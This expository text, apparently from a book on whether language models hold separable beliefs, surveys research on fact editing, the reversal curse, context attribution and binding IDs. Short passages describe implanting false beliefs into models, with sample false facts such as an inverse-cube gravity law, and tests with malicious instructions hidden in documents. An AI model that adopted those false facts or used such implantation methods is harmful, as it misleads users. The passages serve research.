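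Editing facts in a model's weights worked very well in the first tests. Meng and colleagues inserted false facts, one at a time, into GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After each edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable than the inserted one in 75.4 per cent of cases, down from 78.1 per cent before editing.

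But the formula doesn't give Rome a key. When a question starts from Rome and asks for a tower, the layer computes keys for other words, which the edit hardly affects. This would explain why the Eiffel Tower edit described earlier worked in only one direction. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their edits, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse takes two edits.

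### Edited facts and their consequences

Edited models had more trouble with questions that require several steps. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also change its answer to who is married to the prime minister. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of such questions, each depending on a chain of two to four facts. They kept only chains whose individual facts GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could already recall. Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5 per cent of the questions correctly. After ROME had changed one or more facts in each chain, the model could recall 88.3 per cent of the edited facts but answered only 7.4 per cent of the questions correctly. Even this score was generous, because the model had to answer only one of three phrasings of a question correctly.

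Accuracy rose to 19.9 per cent when the model wrote out its steps. A likely reason is that once the model has written "The prime minister is Rishi Sunak", the edited fact is in its context and the next step can use it. The model then only has to recall the fact from its weights as the answer to a direct question.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, traced part of the failure to the order of the layers. To answer the question about Gustave Eiffel's company in one pass, a model has to identify the tower before it can look up the city. If the edit is in layer 5 but the model doesn't identify the tower until layer 10, it has already passed the layer where the new city is stored. They call this "hopping too late". In GPT-J, an edit at layer 5 gave 92.5 per cent accuracy on rephrased questions about the edited fact.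 On two-step questions, accuracy was 28.3 per cent when the edited fact was needed first and 3.9 per cent when it was needed second. Moving the edit to layer 20 reversed the pattern, with 3.3 per cent accuracy when the edited fact was needed first and 10.0 per cent when it was needed second.

They then copied the same fact into six layers. Accuracy rose to 39.8 per cent on questions that needed the edited fact in the second step, but the extra copies damaged other facts. In a separate test, the share of similar subjects that kept their correct answers fell from 76.3 to 17.0 per cent. An edited fact is available only at certain points in the computation, unlike a node in a semantic network, which any search can reach. A sentence in the context has keys and values at every layer, which may be one reason it is easier to use.

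In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) directly compared editing with prompting. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, checks six kinds of consequence, much like those in the table above. For example, after adding a sibling for the musician Prince, they asked for the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson (his full name), the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, and the name of Prince's mother, which should not change. They counted only edits that succeeded and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand.

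With randomly chosen facts, editing the weights with ROME averaged 48.7 per cent on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, while a prompt beginning "Imagine that" averaged 82.5 per cent. On the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the figures were 58.3 and 81.0 per cent. The prompt was also far simpler than the edit and needed no access to the weights.

### The reversal curse

Ordinary training also stores facts in one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They invented celebrities who couldn't have appeared in the model's earlier training data, then fine-tuned it on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that when a prompt gave the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random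 one.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare. Their remedy is to train on each text backwards too, keeping names intact. The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different objective from Llama, scored about 80 per cent on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0 per cent.

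A remedy that made the model store one fact it could use in both directions would look more like giving it a belief. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested for this with two training objectives that hide parts of a sentence and have the model fill them in. On the celebrity data, these reached 86.4 and 45.0 per cent on reversed questions. But accuracy fell to zero when the training never required the model to predict the name that came first in a sentence, so the model had to practise the reverse direction too.

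They then compared the activations for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. A linear classifier also couldn't separate fact-to-reverse steps from certain steps between different facts. For one objective, the reverse was as hard to pick out as an unrelated fact. They conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as separate entries, though they didn't rule out a nonlinear link between the two.

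"The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "Rome is where the Eiffel Tower is" describe the same arrangement, and common sense expects anyone who believes one to believe the other. In these models, even statements this closely related don't change together. A model can gain one without the other, so the two entries are discrete in a sense, but they divide the information more finely than common sense does.

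### The same documents in training and in context

In the experiments on editing and prompting, the prompt and the weight edit differ in content as well as in where they put the fact. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents, and separately put the same documents in the context of the model without fine-tuning. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in context, because the documents were somewhat repetitive and longer contexts caused interference. They measured the probability the model gave to each possible answer, without showing it the options.

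There were four main datasets:

- The invented celebrities from the reversal curse experiments, in 3,600 training examples.
- A hundred comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The test asks whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp.
- Sixty-nine syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp.
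- A hierarchy of 110 categories based on real animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Its 2,200 short articles might say that gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and that abmes are rony (warm-blooded), and the test would ask whether gruds are rony.

On the celebrities, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect with the documents in context and near zero after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four names would have scored about 25 per cent. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always chose names it had learned to produce during training, whatever the description. Context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on the nonsense comparisons. On syllogisms, the model did much better with context than after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still beat chance, perhaps because some valid conclusions follow the same word patterns as their premises.

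In the hierarchy, context helped a little with rephrased facts and more with reversals and syllogisms. It hardly helped when the documents gave only a new category's parent and the model had to infer everything else. For example, if the documents describe a category only as a kind of bird, the model has to infer that it has wings from other documents about birds. One would expect a believer to make this kind of inference, but neither method handled it well.

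Fine-tuning did generalize to some reversals in the hierarchy. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts the model had learned helped it produce them. A model that has learned that birds include eagles might say that eagles are birds because it has also learned that eagles have wings. The model would be relying on association more than logic, but the result shows that the reversal curse is less absolute for facts that belong to a larger body of knowledge.

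They also used the model's ability to reason in context to improve the training data. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences and, with all the documents in context, to write down what followed from each one. Then they fine-tuned on the original text plus these inferences. On the celebrity questions, the fine-tuned model did about as well as a model with the documents in context, and it did better on many of the other tests.

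So a model can answer such questions well from its weights. But the extra documents may have contained the conclusions, or ones very like them. If so, the reasoning took place in the context and training stored its results, so the good answers don't show that the model can derive those conclusions from facts in its weights.

### Learned facts that a model can't retrieve

When a fine-tuned model fails a question, it may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated storage from retrieval in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They first trained one copy of a small model on invented facts in the form "The capital of A is B", and another on the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies identically on new facts, all written as plain statements.

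Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for nearly every new fact. Given "– Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the first copy got 0.0 per cent right and the second 97.7 per cent. Quadrupling the length of the second stage didn't help the first copy. Earlier practice with facts about currencies helped almost as much as practice with capitals, so the practice mostly taught a way of retrieving facts that carried over to capitals.

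Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the activations just before the answer. When they copied those activations from a run with the successful wording into a run with the failing wording, accuracy rose from 0.0 to 96.3 per cent, so the fact was already in the weights.

Jang and colleagues' results weaken the case against separate beliefs in the weights. Elhelo and colleagues' results suggested that different ways of asking for a fact don't draw on a single stored item, but Jang and colleagues' models behave more as if several wordings could reach one stored association, given the right practice. However, Jang and colleagues tested models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and retrieving a capital is much easier than combining it with other facts. Making a fact easier to retrieve might not make it available for inference.

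### Reasoning from a fact without accepting it

When a prompt begins with "Imagine that", the model may treat what follows as a supposition. If so, its good inferences don't show that it has acquired a belief, just as a lawyer can work out what follows from a witness's testimony without believing it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to measure how deeply models believe implanted facts. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, since a lone false sentence leaves too much open (if the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, who built it there?). They supplied this material in three ways:

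- They put it in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 versions written to be as convincing as possible.
- They made weight edits with AlphaEdit, a more recent method than ROME.
- They fine-tuned on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with ordinary web text.

One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model would apply it, Slocum and colleagues asked for smart-oven code, safety advice for a commercial kitchen and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. The model used the false temperature in such tasks after either prompting or document training, but the edits generalized poorly.

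The two successful methods gave different results when the model was challenged. If an instruction told it to rely on common sense, or a second model argued with it for four turns, the prompted model often gave up the fact. The model trained on documents usually defended the fact, and longer reasoning made little difference. The exceptions were the most implausible facts. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the mistake in a text. The Eiffel Tower's move to Rome would presumably be among these exceptions, because it contradicts something that appeared thousands of times in the model's training data.

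So fine-tuning is not always weaker than putting facts in context. Training on thousands of varied documents can make a fact persist and have wide consequences in the model, which the few fixed sentences in the reversal experiments couldn't do. The documents also state many of those consequences, so this method partly resembles Lampinen and colleagues' use of added inferences.

Training can also change how a model treats its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave an 8-billion-parameter model false facts inside a special tag. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source. The original model scored 0.09, mostly because it used the fact but said where it came from. They then trained it on documents about other facts, each with its fact in the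 tag. Training on 100 facts raised the score on new ones to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86. The trained model was still easier to talk out of a fact than one trained on documents about that fact.

This measure is rather strict, because people often remember where they learned something and believe it anyway. Someone who says "according to the timetable, the train leaves at nine" normally believes that it does. Sutradhar and Roger have better evidence from the activations. They translated activations in the middle layers into the words they point towards, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These came up more in the original model when its prompt contained a false fact. By this count, a false fact in the tag looked like a true one in the trained model. The same sentence in the same place can therefore work as a supposition in one model and as something closer to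 a belief in another with different weights.

### When facts in the context fail

Even in the early comparisons, prompting did not always beat editing. In the part of RippleEdits that used recent facts, some questions combined the new fact with another fact about its object, like the question about Italy. On these, GPT-NeoX scored 54.3 per cent after a ROME edit and 29.0 per cent with the fact in its prompt. GPT-3, a much larger model, scored between 31.0 and 69.0 per cent on logical consequences of facts in its prompt, such as that siblings share a mother. It declined to answer in 49 per cent of a sample of such cases. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical consequences as the hardest kind of ripple effect.

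With an outside store, the system also has to find the right sentence. MeLLo, built by Zhong and colleagues, stores edited facts as sentences and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model breaks a question into smaller ones and drafts an answer to each. The program then retrieves the most relevant sentence, and the model checks its draft against it. When the store held the edits for only one question, GPT-J answered 38.9 per cent of questions correctly, about the same as on the original questions before any facts changed. When it held the edits for 3,000 questions, GPT-J's accuracy fell to 14.2 per cent, and GPT-3.5's fell from 52.1 to 30.9 per cent. The sentences were just as separate and readable in the larger store, but the system made much less use of them.

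Long contexts cause trouble even without retrieval. Lampinen and colleagues cut their documents to an eighth because of interference. They also found that the model got much worse at reversals in context when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on some syllogisms with the documents in context than after fine-tuning. These are all older models, and current ones handle far longer texts, but the failures show that a model can't always reason with a sentence in its context.

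### Is better inference evidence of separate beliefs?

Models may reason better with facts in their context because training has taught them to use context well. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, gave networks a task in which an animal's colour and species determined its position on a grid. The network had to work out where a blue alligator belonged from the positions of other animals, such as a blue elephant and a red alligator. Networks that had practised learning similar tasks from their context could recombine colour and species in this way. Untrained networks couldn't make use of the examples in their context, and networks that learned the task through weight changes alone didn't develop the same ability.

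A model can also fail when it has learned the relevant facts. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial facts, then gave them prompts with the same structure as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,", where the right continuation is "Greece". The models had learned the facts but scored near zero because they couldn't infer from the examples which kind of fact to supply. After further training with some of the subjects, they could infer the kind of fact for the others too.

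A defender of the text store can accept all this, because the proposal always included a skilled network to interpret the sentences, as Smolensky's rule interpreter does. When researchers keep the weights fixed and add one sentence, that sentence accounts for the change in the answers, even if reading it takes skill. In that respect, the experiments support the third premise, at least for short texts and simple inferences.

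But they don't show that all the premises of an inference are separate items. To conclude that the Eiffel Tower is in Italy, the model needs the sentence in its context about Rome and the fact that Rome is in Italy. That fact comes from the weights, where it may be stored in the tangled way that Ramsey and colleagues described.

A system can also have either modularity or inference without the other. A semantic network that only looked up its nodes would store each memory separately but draw no conclusions. So failures of inference in edited and fine-tuned models don't prove that their weights lack separate states. Conversely, a network might blend everything in its context into one overall state and still answer correctly. If the prompt contains both of Clouseau's facts, about the hotel and the train, we can't tell from a correct answer which of them led to it.

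## Can one sentence in the context be picked out as the cause of an answer?

Suppose we give a language model the butler's story and Clouseau's two facts about the hotel and the train, then ask whether the butler is lying, and the model says he is. Researchers call tracing such an answer to parts of the prompt "context attribution". *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes text that supports an answer, as a footnote does, from text that causes the model to give it. A sentence the model misreads can cause an answer without supporting it. Causal separability is about causes, so testing it requires changing the prompt or the computation and observing the effect on the answer.

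### Deleting sentences

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one sentence at a time and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. It needs one extra run of the model per sentence, which takes a lot of compute for long prompts. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that a program can estimate all these effects with a number of runs that depends on the required accuracy but not on the prompt's length. The proof assumes that the model's output responds smoothly enough to partly suppressing a piece of text.

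ContextCite deletes many sentences at once. Let v be a list of ones and zeros that says which sentences stay in, and let f(v) be the probability that the model gives its original answer from what is left. The program draws random lists v₁, v₂ and so on, keeping each sentence with probability one half, and runs the model on each. It converts every probability to a logit, g(v) = log[f(v)/(1 − f(v))], because a probability can't go above 1 or below 0 and a linear formula can. Then it looks for the constant b and the weights w that minimise

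Σ_k (g(v_k) − b − Σ_i w_i v_ki)² + λ Σ_i |w_i|.

The first part is the error in predicting the results of the deletions. The second part penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The weight w_i is the score of sentence i. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to score a context of 98 sentences, because only two sentences mattered much.

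Good scores should predict how new deletions from the context will affect the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared four methods by the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, where 1 is perfect. With Llama 3 8B and questions that draw on several documents, ContextCite scored 0.87 and AttriBoT, a fast approximation to leave-one-out, scored 0.76. The method from *TracLLM* (2025), which searches long contexts for the texts that contributed most, scored 0.71, and the method from *TokenShapley* (2025), which scores single tokens, scored 0.12. The test favours ContextCite because ContextCite fits its weights to the results of such deletions.

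Attribution works well when one sentence is responsible for the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in documents, and their attribution method, ContextCite, gave these instructions the highest score more than 95 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that a single sentence in a long context can change what a model does.

### Two sufficient reasons

Clouseau's evidence is harder to separate, because either fact is enough. The following probabilities are invented for illustration:

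| Evidence in the prompt | Probability of "lying" |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.10 |
| Hotel only | 0.90 |
| Train only | 0.90 |
| Both facts | 0.95 |

Deleting the hotel sentence from the full prompt lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90, and so does deleting the train sentence instead. Deleting both lowers it by 0.85, even though the separate drops of 0.05 suggest that neither sentence matters much.

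The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this result. It adds the sentences one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the increase that each one brings. The hotel sentence adds 0.80 if it comes first and 0.05 if the train sentence is already there, so its value is

½(0.90 − 0.10) + ½(0.95 − 0.90) = 0.425.

The train sentence also gets 0.425, so the two add up to the full 0.85. This is a sensible way to share credit, and *MaxShapley* (2025) uses it for the sources behind a search engine's answer.

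The leave-one-out figure measures how much the answer depends on one sentence when everything else stays in place, and the Shapley value measures the sentence's share of the combined effect. Neither shows which sentence the model used, because both are calculated entirely from the four probabilities in the table, and quite different mechanisms could produce those probabilities. For example, a model that relies almost wholly on the hotel sentence, and uses the train sentence only when the hotel sentence is missing, could get the same scores as a model that always combines the two.

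ContextCite doesn't help here either. If we fit its linear formula to these four cases without the penalty, the sentences get equal weights. The formula then predicts a probability of about 0.22 with no evidence and 0.78 with one fact, because a sum of separate contributions can't represent that either fact alone is enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many sources repeat the same information.

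In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose crediting a piece of text only with the information it adds to everything else in the prompt. In their example, someone asks the way to a café, one person says to turn left after two blocks, and another repeats the advice. They want the credit to go to the first speaker. But their formula gives two exact duplicates a score of zero each, because neither adds information to the other.

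It may be better to describe which inputs are enough to produce the answer. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, runs the model on each of two inputs separately. If only one input reproduces the answer the model gives with both, the answer is attributed to that input. If each does, the label is "either", and if neither does, it is "both". Clouseau's evidence would be labelled "either", which is accurate but doesn't show how the model reached its answer this time.

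Real documents often give the same evidence more than once. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied long reports in which, for example, a sentence repeats a figure from a chart. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they covered up the passage that the benchmark lists as the source. When the fact also appeared elsewhere in the input, 76 to 94 per cent of the answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they covered every copy they had found, only 20 to 53 per cent did. They tested each model on only 25 to 32 questions, but the gap was large in all four models. ContextCite split the credit among the copies, so the listed passage got about a third of the score it would otherwise have had.

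The model's weights can also hold the information in a sentence, in which case deleting the sentence from the context may not change the answer. Trinh and colleagues trained models on the sources of half the passages in a cybersecurity test, then adapted the four attribution methods to tell those passages from the rest. The best result was 52 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A low attribution score can therefore mean that a sentence was irrelevant, or that the model had the same information from somewhere else.

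### Which sentence did the model use?

Whether an answer would change without a sentence is a different question from whether the model used that sentence in the actual run. Yuan and colleagues point out that if two passages state the same fact, covering either or both cannot show which one the model used. Researchers have to intervene inside the network to find out.

One way to test whether a sentence caused the answer is to block attention to it. The model predicts the first word of its answer at the last position of the prompt. A researcher can leave the hotel sentence in the prompt but set the attention weights from that last position to the sentence to zero. If the verdict changes, it depended on information that the last position took directly from the sentence.

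An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how blocking a passage affects an attention head. Let a be the share of the head's attention that goes to the passage, P the part of its output that comes from the passage, and U the part from everything else. Blocking changes the output from P + U to U/(1 − a), because softmax spreads the freed attention over the remaining tokens. If half the attention went to the hotel sentence, blocking it doubles what the head takes from the rest of the prompt, including the train sentence. The train sentence may then produce the same verdict even if it contributed little to it before.

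Blocking can also miss influence that arrives indirectly. The question's tokens have already attended to the hotel sentence and may carry information from it to the last position. Kukreja and colleagues found signs of this when they put irrelevant text in front of prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". The text lowered the right answer's raw score, which the model converts into a probability. Blocking the middle layers' attention heads from reading this text at the last position raised the score by at most 0.17. Leaving the text readable but replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from a run without it recovered between 41 and 90 per cent of the loss. Most of the text's effect on those outputs therefore seems to have come by routes other than the blocked attention.

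A researcher could block those routes by preventing every later token from attending to the hotel sentence. But that is almost the same as deleting the sentence, and the model could still use the train sentence instead. So a narrow block may miss some of the hotel sentence's influence, while a complete block produces a different run from the one we wanted to explain.

It may be better to keep the attention weights fixed and change only the values that the heads read. Kukreja and colleagues did this with heads that copy words forward. They replaced the value at one position with the value for a different word, and the heads' outputs moved towards the new word. Since the attention weights hadn't changed, the shift must have come from the word's content. A similar test on the hotel and train sentences could measure what each contributed to the computation, even if the verdict stayed the same.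 It might show that both contributed, which would be consistent with common sense. But it would cover only the heads and positions that the researcher examined, and a sentence can contribute to a head's output without affecting the verdict.

The problem gets worse if the model writes before it answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the source of the birth year may hardly affect the second sentence, because the first still supports it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deals with this by tracing influence from the prompt through each generated token to the answer.

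### Irrelevant sentences and changes of order

Functional discreteness also requires that a sentence not affect unrelated answers, but irrelevant text does change some of them. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. The overall accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5.5 moved by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks, but its accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others. On the benchmark where gpt-5.5 was least stable, the average change per question, in either direction, was 4.9 points after a correction for random variation, and accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 12.2 points. For Mistral-Large-3, the equivalent fall reached 53.2 points. Accuracy fell on different questions for different models.

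Kukreja and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Putting "Computers are useful" before the question about Germany lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1, although the sentence says nothing about capitals. In the heads they examined, the irrelevant text reduced how much the heads took from the question, rather than pushing directly against the right answer. Blocking attention to the irrelevant text in about ten heads, roughly 1 per cent of the total, recovered 57 per cent of the accuracy lost to distraction on four other tasks, and the models kept most of the benefit of helpful passages. Training can also help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents cut one model's scores on factual questions by 30 to 40 per cent, and that practice with such documents reduced the loss to 10 per cent. So at least part of the interference is separate from the ability to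 use evidence.

The order of the context also affects the answer. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models prompts containing many labelled items and found gaps of at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst orders. Models generally did best when the items with the majority label came first. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), reordering the same medical evidence changed between 29.0 and 52.9 per cent of final diagnosis outcomes. A model may also change its answer when it sees the same order twice, so *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) subtracts the rate of those changes before attributing any effect to order. Models trained to reason at length are generally less sensitive to order, according to *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026).

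Order effects are weak evidence against separate causal roles, because people show them too, and few would conclude that people have no separate beliefs. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that reversing the premises of an argument changes the conclusions people draw, and finds that it also stops many models from committing certain fallacies. A model can also represent order internally and still reason well. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) shuffled the rules in small mathematical problems and found that the more accurate of 16 models tended to represent the different orders more distinctly.

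A cause can also be distinct from other causes even when its effect depends on them, as a match is distinct from the oxygen it needs to light a fire. However, order effects mean that the hotel sentence's contribution can change between prompts, so an attribution score applies only to a particular arrangement of the text.

Distraction is more of a problem for the text-store proposal, because it affects answers unrelated to the added sentence. Attention weights sum to one, so a sentence can gain attention only at the expense of other tokens. Adding a sentence to a prompt therefore usually weakens the others a little, which is enough to change the answer to a small share of questions. In a semantic network, a node can be added without weakening the existing ones.

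## How does a model represent a sentence it has read?

Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Anyone can delete one sentence and leave the other intact. But attention lets the model's vectors at "physicist" draw on everything before it, including the sentence about Greg. If the vectors blended the two sentences, the model would not have a separate state for each.

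The model also has to represent which job belongs to whom. A bare record that the text mentions Greg, Laura, a nurse and a physicist would be the same if the jobs were reversed. Psychologists call this the binding problem. They study, for example, how someone who sees a green square and a blue circle avoids confusing them with a blue square and a green circle. The model has to hold the pairing in its activations, because nothing in training settled what this particular Greg does and so the weights can't already contain it.

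### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model attaches matching tags, called binding IDs, to words that belong together. The tags are vectors, which the model adds to the vectors for the words themselves:

activation at "Greg" = f(Greg) + b₀
activation at "nurse" = g(nurse) + c₀
activation at "Laura" = f(Laura) + b₁
activation at "physicist" = g(physicist) + c₁

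When someone asks about Greg's job, the model retrieves the job whose tag corresponds to Greg's. If this is right, swapping the tags on "nurse" and "physicist" should make the model answer that Greg is a physicist and Laura is a nurse.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model with texts such as one in which Alice lived in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They subtracted the activations at the first country from those at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples, so that the parts specific to each country cancelled out and left c₁ − c₀. They then added this difference to the activations at the first country and subtracted it from those at the second. The model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its accuracy, judged against the original text, fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Exchanging the tags on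 the names had the same effect, and exchanging both sets restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length hardly changed the answers.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing functional discreteness. They replaced the activations at one person's country with activations from a text that named a different country. The answer about that person changed to match the new country, and the answer about the other person stayed the same. However, they held the activations at all later tokens fixed. In an ordinary run, changing a word also changes the activations of the words after it, so the experiment shows that the stored pieces are separable but doesn't show that the model computes them independently.

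The tags seem to be general-purpose labels. In texts with three people and three countries, the task's own tags gave 88 per cent accuracy, tags from a task about fruits gave 80 per cent, and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. They say that a model "believes" a text, but only as shorthand for its answers fitting the text.

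Binding IDs don't depend on the transformer design. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". Exchanging the binding IDs switched the answer in every test, both in a transformer and in a plain feed-forward network without attention, a much larger relative of Network A. The result depended on varied training data. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, the exchange worked 23 per cent of the time. So networks of roughly the kind that Ramsey and colleagues discussed can learn to keep pairs of items distinct, although they do this in temporary activations, whereas standing beliefs would have to be in the weights.

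### Order and relations

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, moving the activations to different positions in the text barely changed the answers, so the model wasn't simply finding the word next to "Alice". But the tags appear to record order. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model lists of seven items and the boxes that held them. One list began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They found a direction in the activations along which the boxes lined up in order of appearance. When they shifted the activation for Box Z one step in that direction, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone. Further steps produced later items, though the model sometimes skipped or repeated one. They also built texts with filler words and repeated statements to separate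 an item's order from its token position.

If tags record order, the model's internal representation of a fact depends on the facts around it. Putting "Maria is a pilot" before the sentence about Greg would make Greg the second person and "nurse" the second job. Because both tags change together, the model can still give the same answer about Greg, though its internal state changes slightly. This need not violate functional discreteness, since the model loses no information about Greg.

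Real texts usually say several things about each person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used passages that said, for instance, where Sean and Jose were each born and where each lives now. In Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters, the activations for the cities formed a grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other. Two to five dimensions, out of thousands, were enough to locate a city in the grid.

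They then asked questions of the form "like Sean to Phoenix, Jose to?", where Phoenix is Sean's birthplace. Shifting the activation at the example city by one relation lowered the score for the original answer and raised the score for the answer in the next cell. These cells, each holding one value for one person and one relation, are the closest thing in this research to a separate state for each proposition. They are not completely distinct, though, because similar relations, such as working as a coach and serving as an editor, had similar places in the grid.

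### Decoding "Greg is a nurse"

If the model stores facts in this way, an outsider should be able to read them from its activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a decoder that turns activations into statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). It works in three steps:

1. For each name, country, food and occupation on a fixed list, the decoder has a vector, calculated from the model's average activations for that word. It compares each token's activation with these vectors and reports the best match, or nothing if every match is weak. This finds Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist.
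2. It measures how strongly the activation for each occupation is bound to the activation for each name.
3. It pairs each occupation with the name that has the strongest binding, and outputs the statement.

For the second step, Feng and colleagues needed the directions in which binding vectors lie. They took a text about two people and removed the difference between their tags, so that the model could only guess and gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5. They then calculated which small changes x at a name and y at an attribute would together raise this probability, F(x, y). The matrix of second derivatives

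H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF(x, y)

captures these matching directions. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to carry the binding.

They tested the decoder on a 13-billion-parameter model, with texts that gave the country, occupation and favourite food of each of two people. It recovered all six facts without error in 97 per cent of simple texts, 55 per cent of short stories and 26 per cent of Spanish translations of the stories. It scored 0.99, 0.90 and 0.78 on a more lenient measure, which divides the number of correct statements by the number of distinct statements in the decoded and true sets combined. The model's answers when asked directly scored 1.00, 0.98 and 0.78. With a random set of directions in the second step, the decoder scored 0.33 on the simple texts, so recognising the words was not enough.

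The decoded facts often stayed right when the model's answers went wrong. When the model was told to "Always answer the opposite", its answers about the simple texts scored 0.49 on the lenient measure, while the decoder still scored 0.99. Feng and colleagues also trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly. Its answers then scored zero, while the decoder scored 0.68, though it recovered all six facts in only 9 per cent of texts. This resembles the difference between what people believe and what they say, since being told to give false answers doesn't change what someone believes. But a model can accurately record what a text says without accepting it.

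In a third test, the text implied that a nurse was male and a chief executive female. The model's answers were less accurate on such texts than on stereotypical ones. The decoder was much less biased than the answers, but it too was less accurate on these texts, so some of the bias seems to enter when the model binds the words, before it answers. In the grid study, Dai and colleagues' method of locating an attribute was 95 per cent accurate on stereotypical texts of this kind and 94 per cent accurate on those that went against the stereotype.

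These results are good evidence of semantic interpretability, but only in a very limited domain. The decoder covers three relations, and it did not clearly separate the second person from the third in a text about three people. It also needs someone to supply the list of possible names and jobs in advance.

### Three ways of retrieving a fact

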